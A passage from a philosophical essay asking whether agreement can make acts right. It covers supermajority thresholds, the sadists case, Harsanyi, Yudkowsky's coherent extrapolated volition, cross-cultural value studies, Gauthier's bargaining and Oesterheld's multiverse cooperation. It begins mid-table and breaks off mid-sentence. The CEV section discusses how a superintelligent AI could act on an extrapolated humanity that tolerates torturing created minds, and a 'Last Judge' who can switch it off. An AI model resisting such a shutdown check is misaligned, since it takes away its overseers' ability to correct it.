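|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 0% |
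| 6 | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| 7 | No | Yes | 82% |
| 8 | No | Yes | 96% |
| 9 | No | No | Over 99% |

People's moral opinions are not random, and enough agents may agree about gratuitous cruelty to meet any of these thresholds. But agents disagree most about the questions for which people want a theory, so the standard will often give no verdict on those questions.

In *Local Supermajorities*, Cariani (2015) explores rules whose threshold varies with the pattern of opinions, so that it is no higher than necessary. One of his aims is that if a majority accepts a whole set of judgements, the group should accept it too. This is attractive for a committee, but if such a rule defined rightness, the share of agents needed to make one act right could depend on what they think about other acts.

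### What counts as the default

Ana has to do something on Saturday, even if no verdict reaches the threshold. In politics, the status quo usually applies in such cases. If a proposed amendment to the United States Constitution doesn't get the very large majorities it needs, the existing text stays in force. Morality has no equivalent text, so the theorist has to choose a default.

Suppose the threshold is two thirds, and 60 per cent of the agents would choose against killing a hen for dinner while 40 per cent would choose it. Neither side reaches the threshold, so the verdict depends on the default. Killing the hen is permissible if an act is permissible unless two thirds would choose against it, but wrong if an act is wrong unless two thirds would choose it.

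A minority of just over one third can keep either default in place. If acts are permissible by default, slaveholders who made up 35 per cent of the agents could keep slavery permissible. If acts are wrong by default, 35 per cent who disapproved of interracial marriage could keep it wrong. Taking existing customs as the default would favour whichever of these groups had already made its view the custom.

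The principle that people should be free to do as they like unless there is a good case against it could justify treating acts as permissible by default. It is sensible, but it is a moral principle, so on this theory it can be correct only if two thirds of the agents support it. Without that support, the theory needs another default to settle whether the principle itself is correct.

Lowering the threshold to a bare majority removes this bias, except when there is a tie, but makes circles and contradictions easier to produce.

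### A thousand sadists and one victim

Suppose a thousand sadists want to watch a man being tortured, and he is the only other agent. Then 1,000 of the 1,001 agents, or 99.9 per cent, would choose the torture, which is enough to pass every proposed threshold short of unanimity. Giving the sadists more information may not help, because they already know how much he will suffer, and his suffering is what they enjoy.

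If the theorist enlarged the class to all of humanity, the sadists would be outvoted. But torture would then be wrong because sadists are rare, and would become right if they were common enough. Unanimity protects the man a little better, since the torture can't be right if he would not choose it. But if acts are permissible unless everyone would choose against them, the torture is still permissible, because a thousand agents would not choose against it.

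The standard fails here partly because it counts a vote for a moment's amusement as much as a vote to escape agony. Casella and Gelman, who study ways of improving referendums, point out that majority voting ignores how strongly people feel and so can greatly harm a minority. Suppose each sadist gains one unit of welfare from the torture and the man loses 5,000. If we add these up, the loss exceeds the total gain by 4,000, and the torture is wrong.

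The act is wrong only if there are fewer than 5,000 sadists. Counting intensity is an improvement, but enough small pleasures can still outweigh one man's agony, as in Scanlon's case of Jones and the football viewers.

Strength of feeling may not be what matters anyway. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His stronger desire seems to deserve less weight, because what Ms B reads is up to her. Similarly, Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, says that if we judge only by amounts of utility, we can't distinguish between the utility a starving person gets from being fed and the utility he gets from indulging his sadism.

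### Leaving out malicious desires

The economist John Harsanyi proposed removing such desires before counting, in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He was a utilitarian who added up preferences weighted by strength, but the same filter would work for votes.

Harsanyi defines people's "true" preferences in the usual way, as those they would have with better information and reasoning. He then excludes some of these, including preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His reason is that our moral commitments to other people rest on "general goodwill and human sympathy", and goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi keeps the sadist in the moral community but excludes the hostile part of his personality. The sadist's desire to watch the torture therefore doesn't count, though his ordinary desires, such as wanting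 dinner, still do. Once that desire is excluded for all thousand sadists, the victim's preference is the only one left to consider.

The result is clearly better, but Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. A preference doesn't qualify just because satisfying it would frustrate somebody else, since everyone who competes for a job has a preference like that. Defining antisocial preferences as those directed against other people's preferences would include many moral attitudes, such as Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that the exclusion has a simple moral motive, which no purely formal test would capture.

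Resentment is a good test of this charge. An enslaved man may resent his owner and want him to lose his power. Harsanyi's list seems to exclude this desire along with the sadist's. If we think it should count because the man has been wronged, we are using a judgement about right and wrong to decide which desires help determine what is right and wrong.

A more formal rule would count only what people want for their own lives. The victim's desire concerns his own body and the sadists' desires concern somebody else's, so only his counts. This rule doesn't mention malice, but it also excludes the desires of everyone who wants the victim spared out of compassion, and every bystander's opinion about whether Ana should keep her promise. Deciding what belongs to a person's own life isn't neutral either. A slaveholder might say that his plantation is his own business, and to answer him we need a view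 about what people have a right to control.

Mixed motives are also a practical problem. Vallentyne (1991) notes in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* that almost everyone has some racist, sexist, envious, meddlesome or malicious attitudes. Excluding everyone who has them would leave hardly anyone. If we are adding up welfare, we can try to subtract the suspect part. A football fan might get 7 units of pleasure from good play and 3 from the other side's humiliation, and we could count only the 7. But we can't divide a vote this way. If a voter favours a harsh prison sentence partly to protect the public and partly because he likes to think of the prisoner suffering, we have to ask how he would vote without the malice, and he may have no settled answer.

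Sen and Williams see a further danger in this kind of filter. Most utilitarians think that people who hold other moral views are confused, and Harsanyi already discounts preferences that rest on confusion. If he extended this discounting far enough, he would count only the preferences of people who agreed with utilitarianism. Supporters of any other moral view could do the same, and would then have a supermajority for whatever they already believed.

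Harsanyi can accept much of this criticism. He admits he has no clear test for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and says that finding one would be a major step forward. He also denies that reason alone commits anyone to a humane morality. He starts openly from sympathy and works out what it requires. But someone who says that agreement makes acts right can't start from sympathy, because the sadists' agreement is as real as anyone else's, and on that theory sadism isn't wrong until people agree that it is.

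## Whether humans would agree after reflection

A supermajority rule works best when the agents resemble one another, and humans resemble one another far more than possible minds do. So a theorist might consider only humans, and ask what most of them would want if they were better informed and more reflective. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the best-known account of this approach, as part of a plan for a superintelligent AI.

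### What would be extrapolated

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition. To work out someone's volition, the AI would start from a detailed model of their mind and change it in four ways.

- **They know more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **They think faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes gets the equivalent of another week to think, and finds a simpler way.
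- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred has decided to kill Steve, and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates him, and also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
- **They have grown up farther together.** The model includes people's influence on one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

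The third change resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious desires, but it discounts only the desires a person would disown. A man who hated Steve and was content to go on hating him might keep his malicious desire.

Extrapolating even one person's wishes may give unclear results. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for an extrapolation that could have several results, and "muddle" for one that contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only while they don't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

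### How the wishes combine

On this account, wishes cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree, have little spread or muddle, and meet no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but we could multiply each group's share by the strength of its preference. If the minority's preference has a strength of 8 and the majority's a strength of 1, the minority wins by 80 to 60.

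If the AI finds that there is nothing humanity wants in this sense, it is supposed to shut down safely rather than force an agreement. Yudkowsky would first let it try extrapolating to different distances and try a second order for the steps, but nothing more. If the AI could search through thousands of procedures until one gave a coherent answer, the agreement might come from the search and not from the people.

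He also proposed requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there are 100 possible futures of equal size, ruling out one leaves 99, while steering humanity into one gives up the other 99, so a mistaken veto usually does much less harm than a mistaken command. The difference matters most when the AI relies on distant volitions. An 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

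This argument supports only narrow vetoes. A veto on every future in which anybody eats meat would rule out a great deal, so it should need much more agreement. Deciding how narrow a veto is requires a way to measure sets of possible futures, which is as hard to provide as a way to weight possible minds.

A low bar for blocking also protects whatever rules the programmers started with. Two days after writing the proposal, Yudkowsky decided this was a serious fault. He now thought a clear enough win should be able to replace those rules entirely, and he kept the asymmetry mainly as something humanity might choose later.

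### A guide for an AI or a definition of "right"

Yudkowsky was trying to help programmers who might be wrong about ethics. They would have the AI work out what humanity would want, including whether humanity would want to be governed by its extrapolated volition at all, rather than write their own moral principles into it. He wrote that the result would have "no moral authority", and that people who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their minds. He himself would refuse to help with some things even if everyone coherently wanted them.

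The same procedure can also serve as a theory of what "right" means. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, treats the two uses separately. Under the theory of meaning, when Ana asks what is right, she is asking what the extrapolation would yield if it started from her present mind. A pill that made murder attractive to her would change what she wants but not what is right, because "right" as she uses it today refers to the result for her mind before the pill.

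This deals with the pills, but each person's extrapolation starts from a different mind. If Iris and Otto would end up agreeing about the hen, they are now arguing about a single fact. If they would not, Iris can truly call the killing wrong and Otto can truly deny it, as on Lewis's theory when "we" covers only people like the speaker. So the theory can give each person an answer even if humans would not converge, but those answers may differ.

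Some recent proposals for AI do not rely on humans reaching agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) builds on what people need to pursue almost any set of goals, such as accuracy, honesty and predictable rules. It would forbid an AI to deceive people even if idealised humanity approved of some kind deceptions.

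### One person's volition or everyone's

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay about Roko argued that extrapolating the volition of all humanity seems either unnecessary or harmful. If all humans share every right goal that any human has, one person's volition would contain all these goals, and the AI would not need to extrapolate anyone else's. If only some people have certain right goals, the group's volition might leave those goals out.

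The inference in the first half of this dilemma is hasty. If all humans share every right goal, Ana's volition includes all of them, but it may also include goals that are not right, such as a wish to rule Australia. Consulting everyone would remove most such wishes, because other people oppose them.

Consulting more people would also guard against errors in the extrapolation. If the procedure has a 70 per cent chance of getting the right answer from each person, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of nine people give the right answer is about 90 per cent. But in this calculation agreement is only evidence of the right answer, not what makes it right.

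Another reader replied to the second half by distinguishing goals that other people oppose from goals they merely don't share. Nobody else cares whether you get a chocolate bar, so the group's volition can include your wish for one. A wish to kill someone is incompatible with the victim's wish to live, so the group's volition excludes it. When people's goals compete only for resources, each person can get a share. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible gets some, as long as enough material remains for everyone's houses.

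The first reader accepted this but asked what would happen when a right goal conflicted with a wrong one of greater weight. Nobody in the discussion had a good answer. The distinction helps with private goals, but most moral goals concern what other people do. Iris wants nobody to kill hens for dinner, not just to avoid eating them herself, and if most people's extrapolated volitions favour eating chicken strongly enough, they will outweigh hers.

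In 2004, someone asked Yudkowsky a similar question, whether a few unusually wise people might have better goals than everyone else. He answered that an AI can recognise better goals only by relying on somebody's judgement, and that programmers who chose the judges would be imposing their own views on the world. His answer is reasonable for programmers who don't know whether Iris or Otto is right.

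A theorist who defines rightness by the group's volition can escape the second half of the dilemma more easily, because any goal the group excludes is then not right. But terrible outcomes could then count as right. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of people would remain selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, because allowing this would not harm the 80 per cent. He suggests that a "Last Judge" could inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts, and switch the AI off if the outcome is terrible. If the group's volition defined rightness, a judge who stopped the torture would be making a moral mistake.

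### What sixty societies praise

Nobody can extrapolate what people would value after reflection, but there is evidence about what they value now. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

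They used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, sampled from six world regions. For each society, at least one trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read them all and found 1,426 that might be relevant. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged those independently. The two sets of judgements matched in 87 per cent of 9,982 cases, and the readers discussed the rest until they agreed.

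This left 962 observations of a society treating one of the behaviours as good or bad, and in 961 of them the society treated it as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one report, admire open stealing because it shows that the thief is not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe them as approving of respect for property.

This is impressive evidence against the view that societies could value just anything, though it has gaps. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, so about 37 per cent of the 420 possible combinations of society and behaviour are blank. The readers also counted a bare mention of "property rights" as approval, which makes a positive result easier to get. The researchers looked only for values that their theory predicted. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*,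 a review that discusses the study, argues that the theory neglects disgust and the idea of purity.

The results reveal less about final desires. Cooperation helps people achieve many different goals, so a society might praise it as a means to those goals. Curry and colleagues explain the seven values as solutions to recurring problems of social life. People may come to care about loyalty or fairness for its own sake, but an ethnographer's report that they call it good doesn't show whether they value it in that way.

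Much of the agreement also resembles Ana and Ben each wanting the same slice of cake, since groups that share a rule of helping one's own group can still conflict. The instructions for readers gave going to war for one's group as an example of helping it, and described respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least".

Agreement weakens as the descriptions become more specific. The study counts revenge as a form of reciprocity, and every society for which it had evidence approved of reciprocity. But in one earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 societies (60 per cent) prescribed revenge. In another, 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by a victim's relatives, and only 38 considered it a duty. Under a two-thirds rule that counted societies equally, reciprocity would therefore pass but revenge would not.

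The study also doesn't show how people rank these values when they conflict. If Ana's brother needs her on Saturday too, everyone could agree that she should help her family and keep her promises, and still disagree about which she should do.

### What values surveys track

Since 1981, researchers have used the World Values Survey to track how people's values change in many countries. They often summarise the answers on two scales. One runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and covers topics such as religion and obedience. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values and covers topics such as economic security, tolerance and trust.

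Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that societies tend to move towards secular-rational and self-expression values as they industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge work. They add that support for democracy has spread so widely that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic.

Countries' values can move in the same direction without converging. If one country's score for tolerance rises from 20 to 40 while another's rises from 60 to 80, both have become more tolerant, but the gap is still 40 points. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev examined such gaps using survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had diverged worldwide, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, but had become more alike within regions.

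These surveys are also a poor guide to final desires. Someone who puts economic security first may want money for its own sake, or may be worried about next month's rent. If the worry goes away, their answer may change without any change in what they ultimately want. Saying that most people can be trusted expresses a belief about others and may not reflect a desire.

### Whether small differences would grow

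Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this outcome widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

If rightness is grounded in agreement, the only requirement is that people would widely agree after suitable reflection. Whatever they agreed on would be right by definition, so there is no need to show separately that their views would be accurate. They also wouldn't have to act on their reflective desires, because rightness depends only on what those desires are.

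People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree on them may therefore still disagree about what to use them for. Someone who thinks a good life consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants can both support curing diseases. With far better technology, the first might favour a state of constant, undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any wishes left, and the second might find that appalling.

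Moorhouse gives another example in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Some people want the future to remain recognisably human, while others think a great future would have radically different values, and perhaps different kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, so they can work together for now.

People also have reasons to hide their disagreements, or to give them up. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to show that outward conformity can eventually change what people believe. If the pressure disappeared, beliefs that spread because of it might diverge again.

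They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same place are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went. If their directions differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart then, but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles.

The comparison shows how present agreement could mislead us, but it assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If both were heading for the same mountain, a longer walk would bring them closer. Suppose two people's moral views start 10 points apart, and each round of reflection either shrinks or widens the gap by a tenth.

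| Rounds of reflection | Gap if it shrinks | Gap if it widens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 67 |

After two rounds, the gaps are similar enough that a rough survey might not distinguish them. After 20, one pair nearly agrees and the other has little in common. If humanity has completed only a couple of rounds, its present level of agreement is weak evidence of which column it is in.

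### Whether moral progress would continue

Many societies have abandoned slavery and given women more rights, but this may not show that reflection brings people's values closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with modern values were always likely to approve of the changes that produced those values. They also suggest three explanations for the changes, none of which gives a reason to expect the changes to continue.

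One explanation for the spread of liberal values is luck. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread. Another is that liberal values helped industrial and post-industrial economies to grow, an advantage that might disappear once machines do the work. The third is that trade and the fear of war rewarded countries for conforming. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly offers explanations of moral convergence that require no objective moral facts. It replies to Smith's appeal to history, which Sobel also criticised.

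A theory that defines right action by agreement can allow that agreement to have any cause, but people who agreed because of luck or economic pressure might no longer agree after reflection.

Even if past moral progress had a reliable cause, that cause might not settle the questions that remain. Enslaved people, women and ethnic minorities protested, organised and argued for themselves. Chickens can't, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People who don't yet exist also can't argue about whether it would be good to create them. If moral views tend to improve because victims speak up, we should expect less improvement where victims can't.

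### With and without independent moral facts

In their essay's main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, people who reason well might all discover them. But the truth might strike most people as strange or even alien, and they might not want to act on it. If believing that something is right always brings some motivation to do it, people could avoid learning the truth so that they don't become motivated to act on it. If belief brings no such motivation, they could learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who accepts that they ought to give more to charity but doesn't.

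If there are no objective moral facts, what is right might be what people would want after an ideal process of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what makes a process ideal. It would be odd for someone who rejects objectively correct values to believe in an objectively correct process. If each person instead reflects in the way they prefer, they have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simple principles, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. People who decide these things differently may end up with different values even if nobody makes a mistake.

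Their values can also differ in many details. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what sorts of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Suppose a full view of the best future depends on ten such questions, and two people have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Real answers are probably not independent, but the example shows how people can agree on most questions and still have different ideals.

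Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that shared human nature is too weak to bring people to the same detailed view. They think convergence among humans alone is less likely than either almost no convergence or a broader convergence, in which something about the world leads many humans, aliens and AIs to the same view. This counts against restricting the class to humans on the grounds that they are so similar.

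But their standard is very demanding. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small disagreement about the ideal can mean losing nearly all of it. Ana's question about her promise doesn't require such precise agreement. The two utilitarians could disagree about every detail of the ideal future and still both want her to help Ben with the piano. Human nature may be enough to produce a supermajority on promises and gratuitous cruelty, while leaving people divided about hens and about how many people there should be.

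### How facts could bring people together

Correcting factual mistakes is the most promising way to reach further agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could answer many of these factual questions and point out errors in reasoning that people would immediately recognise.

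Suppose 100 people consider Ana's choice. At first 55 want her to help Ben and 45 want her to go to the concert, but 30 of the 45 wrongly believe that Ben has hired movers. Once they learn that he hasn't, they change their minds, and the majority for helping grows from 55 to 85 without any change in final desires.

Learning the facts can also undo agreement. Suppose 20 of the original 55 want Ana to help only because they wrongly believe that Ben has a bad back. When they learn that he is fit, support falls from 85 to 65, just short of two thirds. An optimist therefore has to show that false beliefs divide people more often than they unite them. This is plausible where factions spread false stories about each other, but less plausible where a whole society shares a religious belief that supports its morals.

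*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that coherent extrapolated volition treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes the extrapolation will succeed, but Yudkowsky explicitly allows that it may find nothing coherent. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe a class of disputes that persist even under ideal conditions for resolving them. If some real disputes are like this, better information and patient discussion won't end them. It is hard to test whether they would also survive the much larger changes Yudkowsky imagines.

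Yudkowsky is also hopeful because he thinks hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Suppose 45 per cent of a city are Montagues who want the Capulets harmed, 45 per cent are Capulets who want the Montagues harmed, and 10 per cent wish both families well. A proposal to harm either family has 45 per cent in favour and 55 per cent against, because the 10 per cent side with whichever family is threatened. The margin would be larger if we counted strength of feeling, since most people want to avoid being harmed more than they want to harm others.

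But this works only when the hatred is mutual and the sides are of similar size. If 90 per cent of the city despised the other 10 per cent and had no quarrel among themselves, only the minority's own members would vote against harming it. The minority's safety would then depend on whether enough of the majority, like Fred, wished they were free of their hatred.

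## What agents with different goals would accept as a bargain

The feud between the Montagues and Capulets harms both families, so both might gain from a truce even if no amount of reflection would end their hatred. Some philosophers think that morality as a whole works like this. On their view, an act is right when it fits the terms that agents with different goals would accept because each does better under those terms than with no agreement.

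Agents can agree to a bargain without coming to share final desires, which is an advantage if humans would still disagree after reflection. Each agent might have preferred to get everything it wanted.

### Dividing a farm

Suppose Iris and Otto's aunt dies, leaving a 100-acre farm and a will that doesn't make clear which of them inherits it. Iris wants hens to live out their lives there, while Otto wants to raise hens for meat. Each cares only about how many acres serve their own purpose, and values every acre equally. If they go to court, they will have to sell 40 acres to pay the legal fees, and the winner will take the other 60. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 30 acres on average.

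Any division that gives both of them more than 30 acres is better for both than going to court. To choose among these divisions, each could take what they would expect from court, plus half of what they save by settling. If Iris can expect *a* acres without a deal and Otto can expect *b*, Iris gets

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2.

When *a* and *b* are both 30, she gets 50. Now suppose Otto hires a much better lawyer, who raises his chance of winning to 80 per cent.

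| | Iris without a deal | Otto without a deal | Iris with a deal | Otto with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lawyers | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Otto has the better lawyer | 12 | 48 | 32 | 68 |

Iris should still settle, because 32 acres are better than 12. But if the right use of the farm is whatever the two would agree to, the right amount of land for Iris's hens has fallen by 18 acres because Otto changed lawyers, even though nothing about the hens or the owners' goals has changed. John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, gives the same divisions.

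Gilbert Harman thought that unequal power had shaped ordinary morality in this way. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he tried to explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would mainly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong would not accept it. This plausibly explains what people believe, but it is much less appealing as a standard of right action, because being poor would then be part of the reason the poor have only a weak claim to help.

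### Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*

David Gauthier worked out the most detailed theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that agents have reason to accept moral limits on what they do even if they try to satisfy their own preferences and take no interest in one another's.

Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains is called minimax relative concession. Each person first claims the most they could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The rule then makes the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each concession as a fraction of what that person hoped to gain. With equal lawyers, Iris and Otto each claim 70 acres and settle for 50, so each gives up 20 of the 40 acres they hoped to gain. When Otto has the better lawyer, he claims 88 and settles for 68, while Iris claims 52 and settles for 32. Each again gives up half of what they hoped to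 gain, so the rule alone does not reduce Otto's advantage.

Gauthier therefore added a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargaining with what they gained by making others worse off. He imagined slaveholders who free their slaves to save the cost of coercion, expecting them to go on serving voluntarily, but the freed slaves see no reason to do so. If Otto had improved his chances by bribing the judge, Gauthier's condition would cancel that advantage, but not the advantage of someone who can produce more alone.

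The slavery example shows why terms that rest on coercion may collapse when the coercion stops. But a slaveholder with cheap and reliable guards has no need to stop coercing his slaves, so he has no self-interested reason to give up his advantage before bargaining. Gauthier could still insist that the slaveholder should give it up, but that looks like a moral objection to coercion, and the bargain was supposed to explain what is wrong with coercion.

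People also need a reason to keep a bargain. Ana and Ben each had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in their own project if they left each other alone, instead of 55 if both interfered, but either could raise their own chance to 95 by interfering while the other did not. Gauthier's answer was that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

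Suppose Ben leaves Ana alone only if he thinks she will do the same. If Ana is trustworthy, they recognise each other as trustworthy with probability *p*, and otherwise both interfere. Her percentage chance of success is then 55 + 35*p*. If she plans to cheat, Ben wrongly trusts her with probability *q*, and her percentage chance is 55 + 40*q*. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, she has an 83 per cent chance if she is trustworthy and a 75 per cent chance if she cheats. But if she lies well enough to raise *q* to 0.75, cheating gives her an 85 per cent chance.

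Smith objects to this result in his 2024 paper. He reads Gauthier as holding that only translucent people have moral obligations, which would exempt many normal adults. He makes a similar complaint about Harman's view that obligations depend on shared intentions to cooperate. That view would exempt people whose moral beliefs differ radically from ours, and powerful, selfish people who don't need our cooperation.

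Gauthier could reply that he was looking for reasons that apply even to selfish agents, and that a perfect liar may have no such reasons. That may be true of the liar's reasons, but it is a strange account of obligation, because it implies that Ana's duty not to deceive Ben weakens as she gets better at deceiving him.

### People with nothing to offer

Smith's objection concerns who has duties. An older objection concerns who is owed anything. Suppose Otto can grow 60 sacks of potatoes on his own, and has a neighbour who is too ill to work. Together they can still grow only 60 sacks. Without a deal, Otto has 60 and the neighbour has none, so cooperation gains nothing, and the rule that divided the farm gives the neighbour

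0 + (60 − 60 − 0)/2 = 0.

Gauthier accepted this consequence. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Hume had reached a similar conclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice.

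Someone else can bargain for those who have nothing to offer, as Iris does for the hens. But the hens get land only because she wants them to have it, and they would get none if she preferred golf. A defender of Gauthier could say that bargaining justifies the part of morality that binds people who don't care about each other, and leave the rest to sympathy. This division is sensible, but it means that something other than a bargain makes it right to feed the neighbour.

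### Trade between moral views

Iris can protect hens because she has something Otto wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with different moral views could gain enormously from trades like this one. They ask whether a minority with the correct view of what is good, if there is one, could use such trades to bring about a future that is good by that view, but they do not define rightness by bargains.

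In one example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. In another, people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and utilitarians settle all the other galaxies they can reach, so each group gets nearly everything it wants.

Trade works best when the parties value different things, or when the same resources can serve both. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, and each controls 50 units of resources. If they act separately, each gets 50 units' worth of what it wants. If they pool all 100 units to create a society of blissful and wise people, and each group considers that society 90 per cent as good as one designed for itself alone, each gets 90 units' worth.

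Similar values can leave less room for trade. Two groups that worship different gods may both care about worship above all, but no single act of worship serves both gods. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect smaller gains when each party always wants more resources and has its own very specific best use for them. The parties need enforceable contracts, and a minority needs some bargaining power. Under simple majority rule, the majority could just ban something the minority values highly.

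Threats can destroy much of the value that trade creates. Annie's deal with Bob is a fair exchange if she would have littered anyway, but it is extortion if she took up littering so that Bob would pay her to stop.

Suppose Otto commits himself to keeping hens in cramped cages if Iris refuses to settle. The cages would be as bad for him as losing 4 acres, and as bad for Iris as losing 20. With equal lawyers, not settling is now worth 10 acres to Iris and 26 to Otto. The rule for dividing the farm splits the remaining 64 acres equally, so Iris gets 10 + 32 = 42 acres and Otto gets 26 + 32 = 58. Otto gains 8 acres by making the threat, and he doesn't have to build the cages because they settle.

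If Iris refuses and Otto carries out his threat, both are worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value, especially if bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose each unit of resources spent on harm cancels ten units spent well. Spending 5 of every 100 units on harm then leaves a net value of 95 − 50 = 45, and spending 10 leaves 90 − 100 = −10. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they have not studied threats in depth, and that it isn't obvious all parties would accept a legal system that prevented threats.

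People who judge the future by a standard that doesn't depend on the bargain can at least call a future full of extortion bad. Someone who defines right action by the bargain needs a restriction like Gauthier's to do so. Iris and Otto would both accept a split of 42 and 58 acres, and each does better than without a deal.

### Cooperation with agents we will never meet

Although traders have to be able to affect each other, Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents can have reason to compromise even when they are too far apart ever to interact.

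He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, while a player who defects gets $5. Each cares only about their own money. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

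Suppose the players know that they think alike. A player who decides to cooperate then has evidence that the others will too. If her decision raises the probability she assigns to each of the others cooperating by *r*, she can expect $38*r* more from them, but she gives up $5. Cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes, reject it because one player's choice doesn't cause anyone else's. Oesterheld accepts that no experiment could settle the dispute. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected.

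Several theories in physics imply that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations. If so, some of their members probably reason as we do. Each of their choices may be only weakly correlated with ours, but there are so many that together these correlations could matter a great deal. Oesterheld concludes that we should promote their values where we can do so with little loss to our own, because this makes it more likely that they are doing the same for us.

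The agents who count are those who reason about correlated choices, care about what happens in distant places, and can gain from a compromise. They don't have to be able to help us, because if we leave out agents who can't repay us, that is evidence that stronger agents are leaving us out. This protects the weak better than Gauthier's theory does, but a hen doesn't reason about correlated choices, so she counts only if some agents who do also care about creatures like her.

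**Their weights** come from the gains that each agent makes. Oesterheld argues that every participant should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

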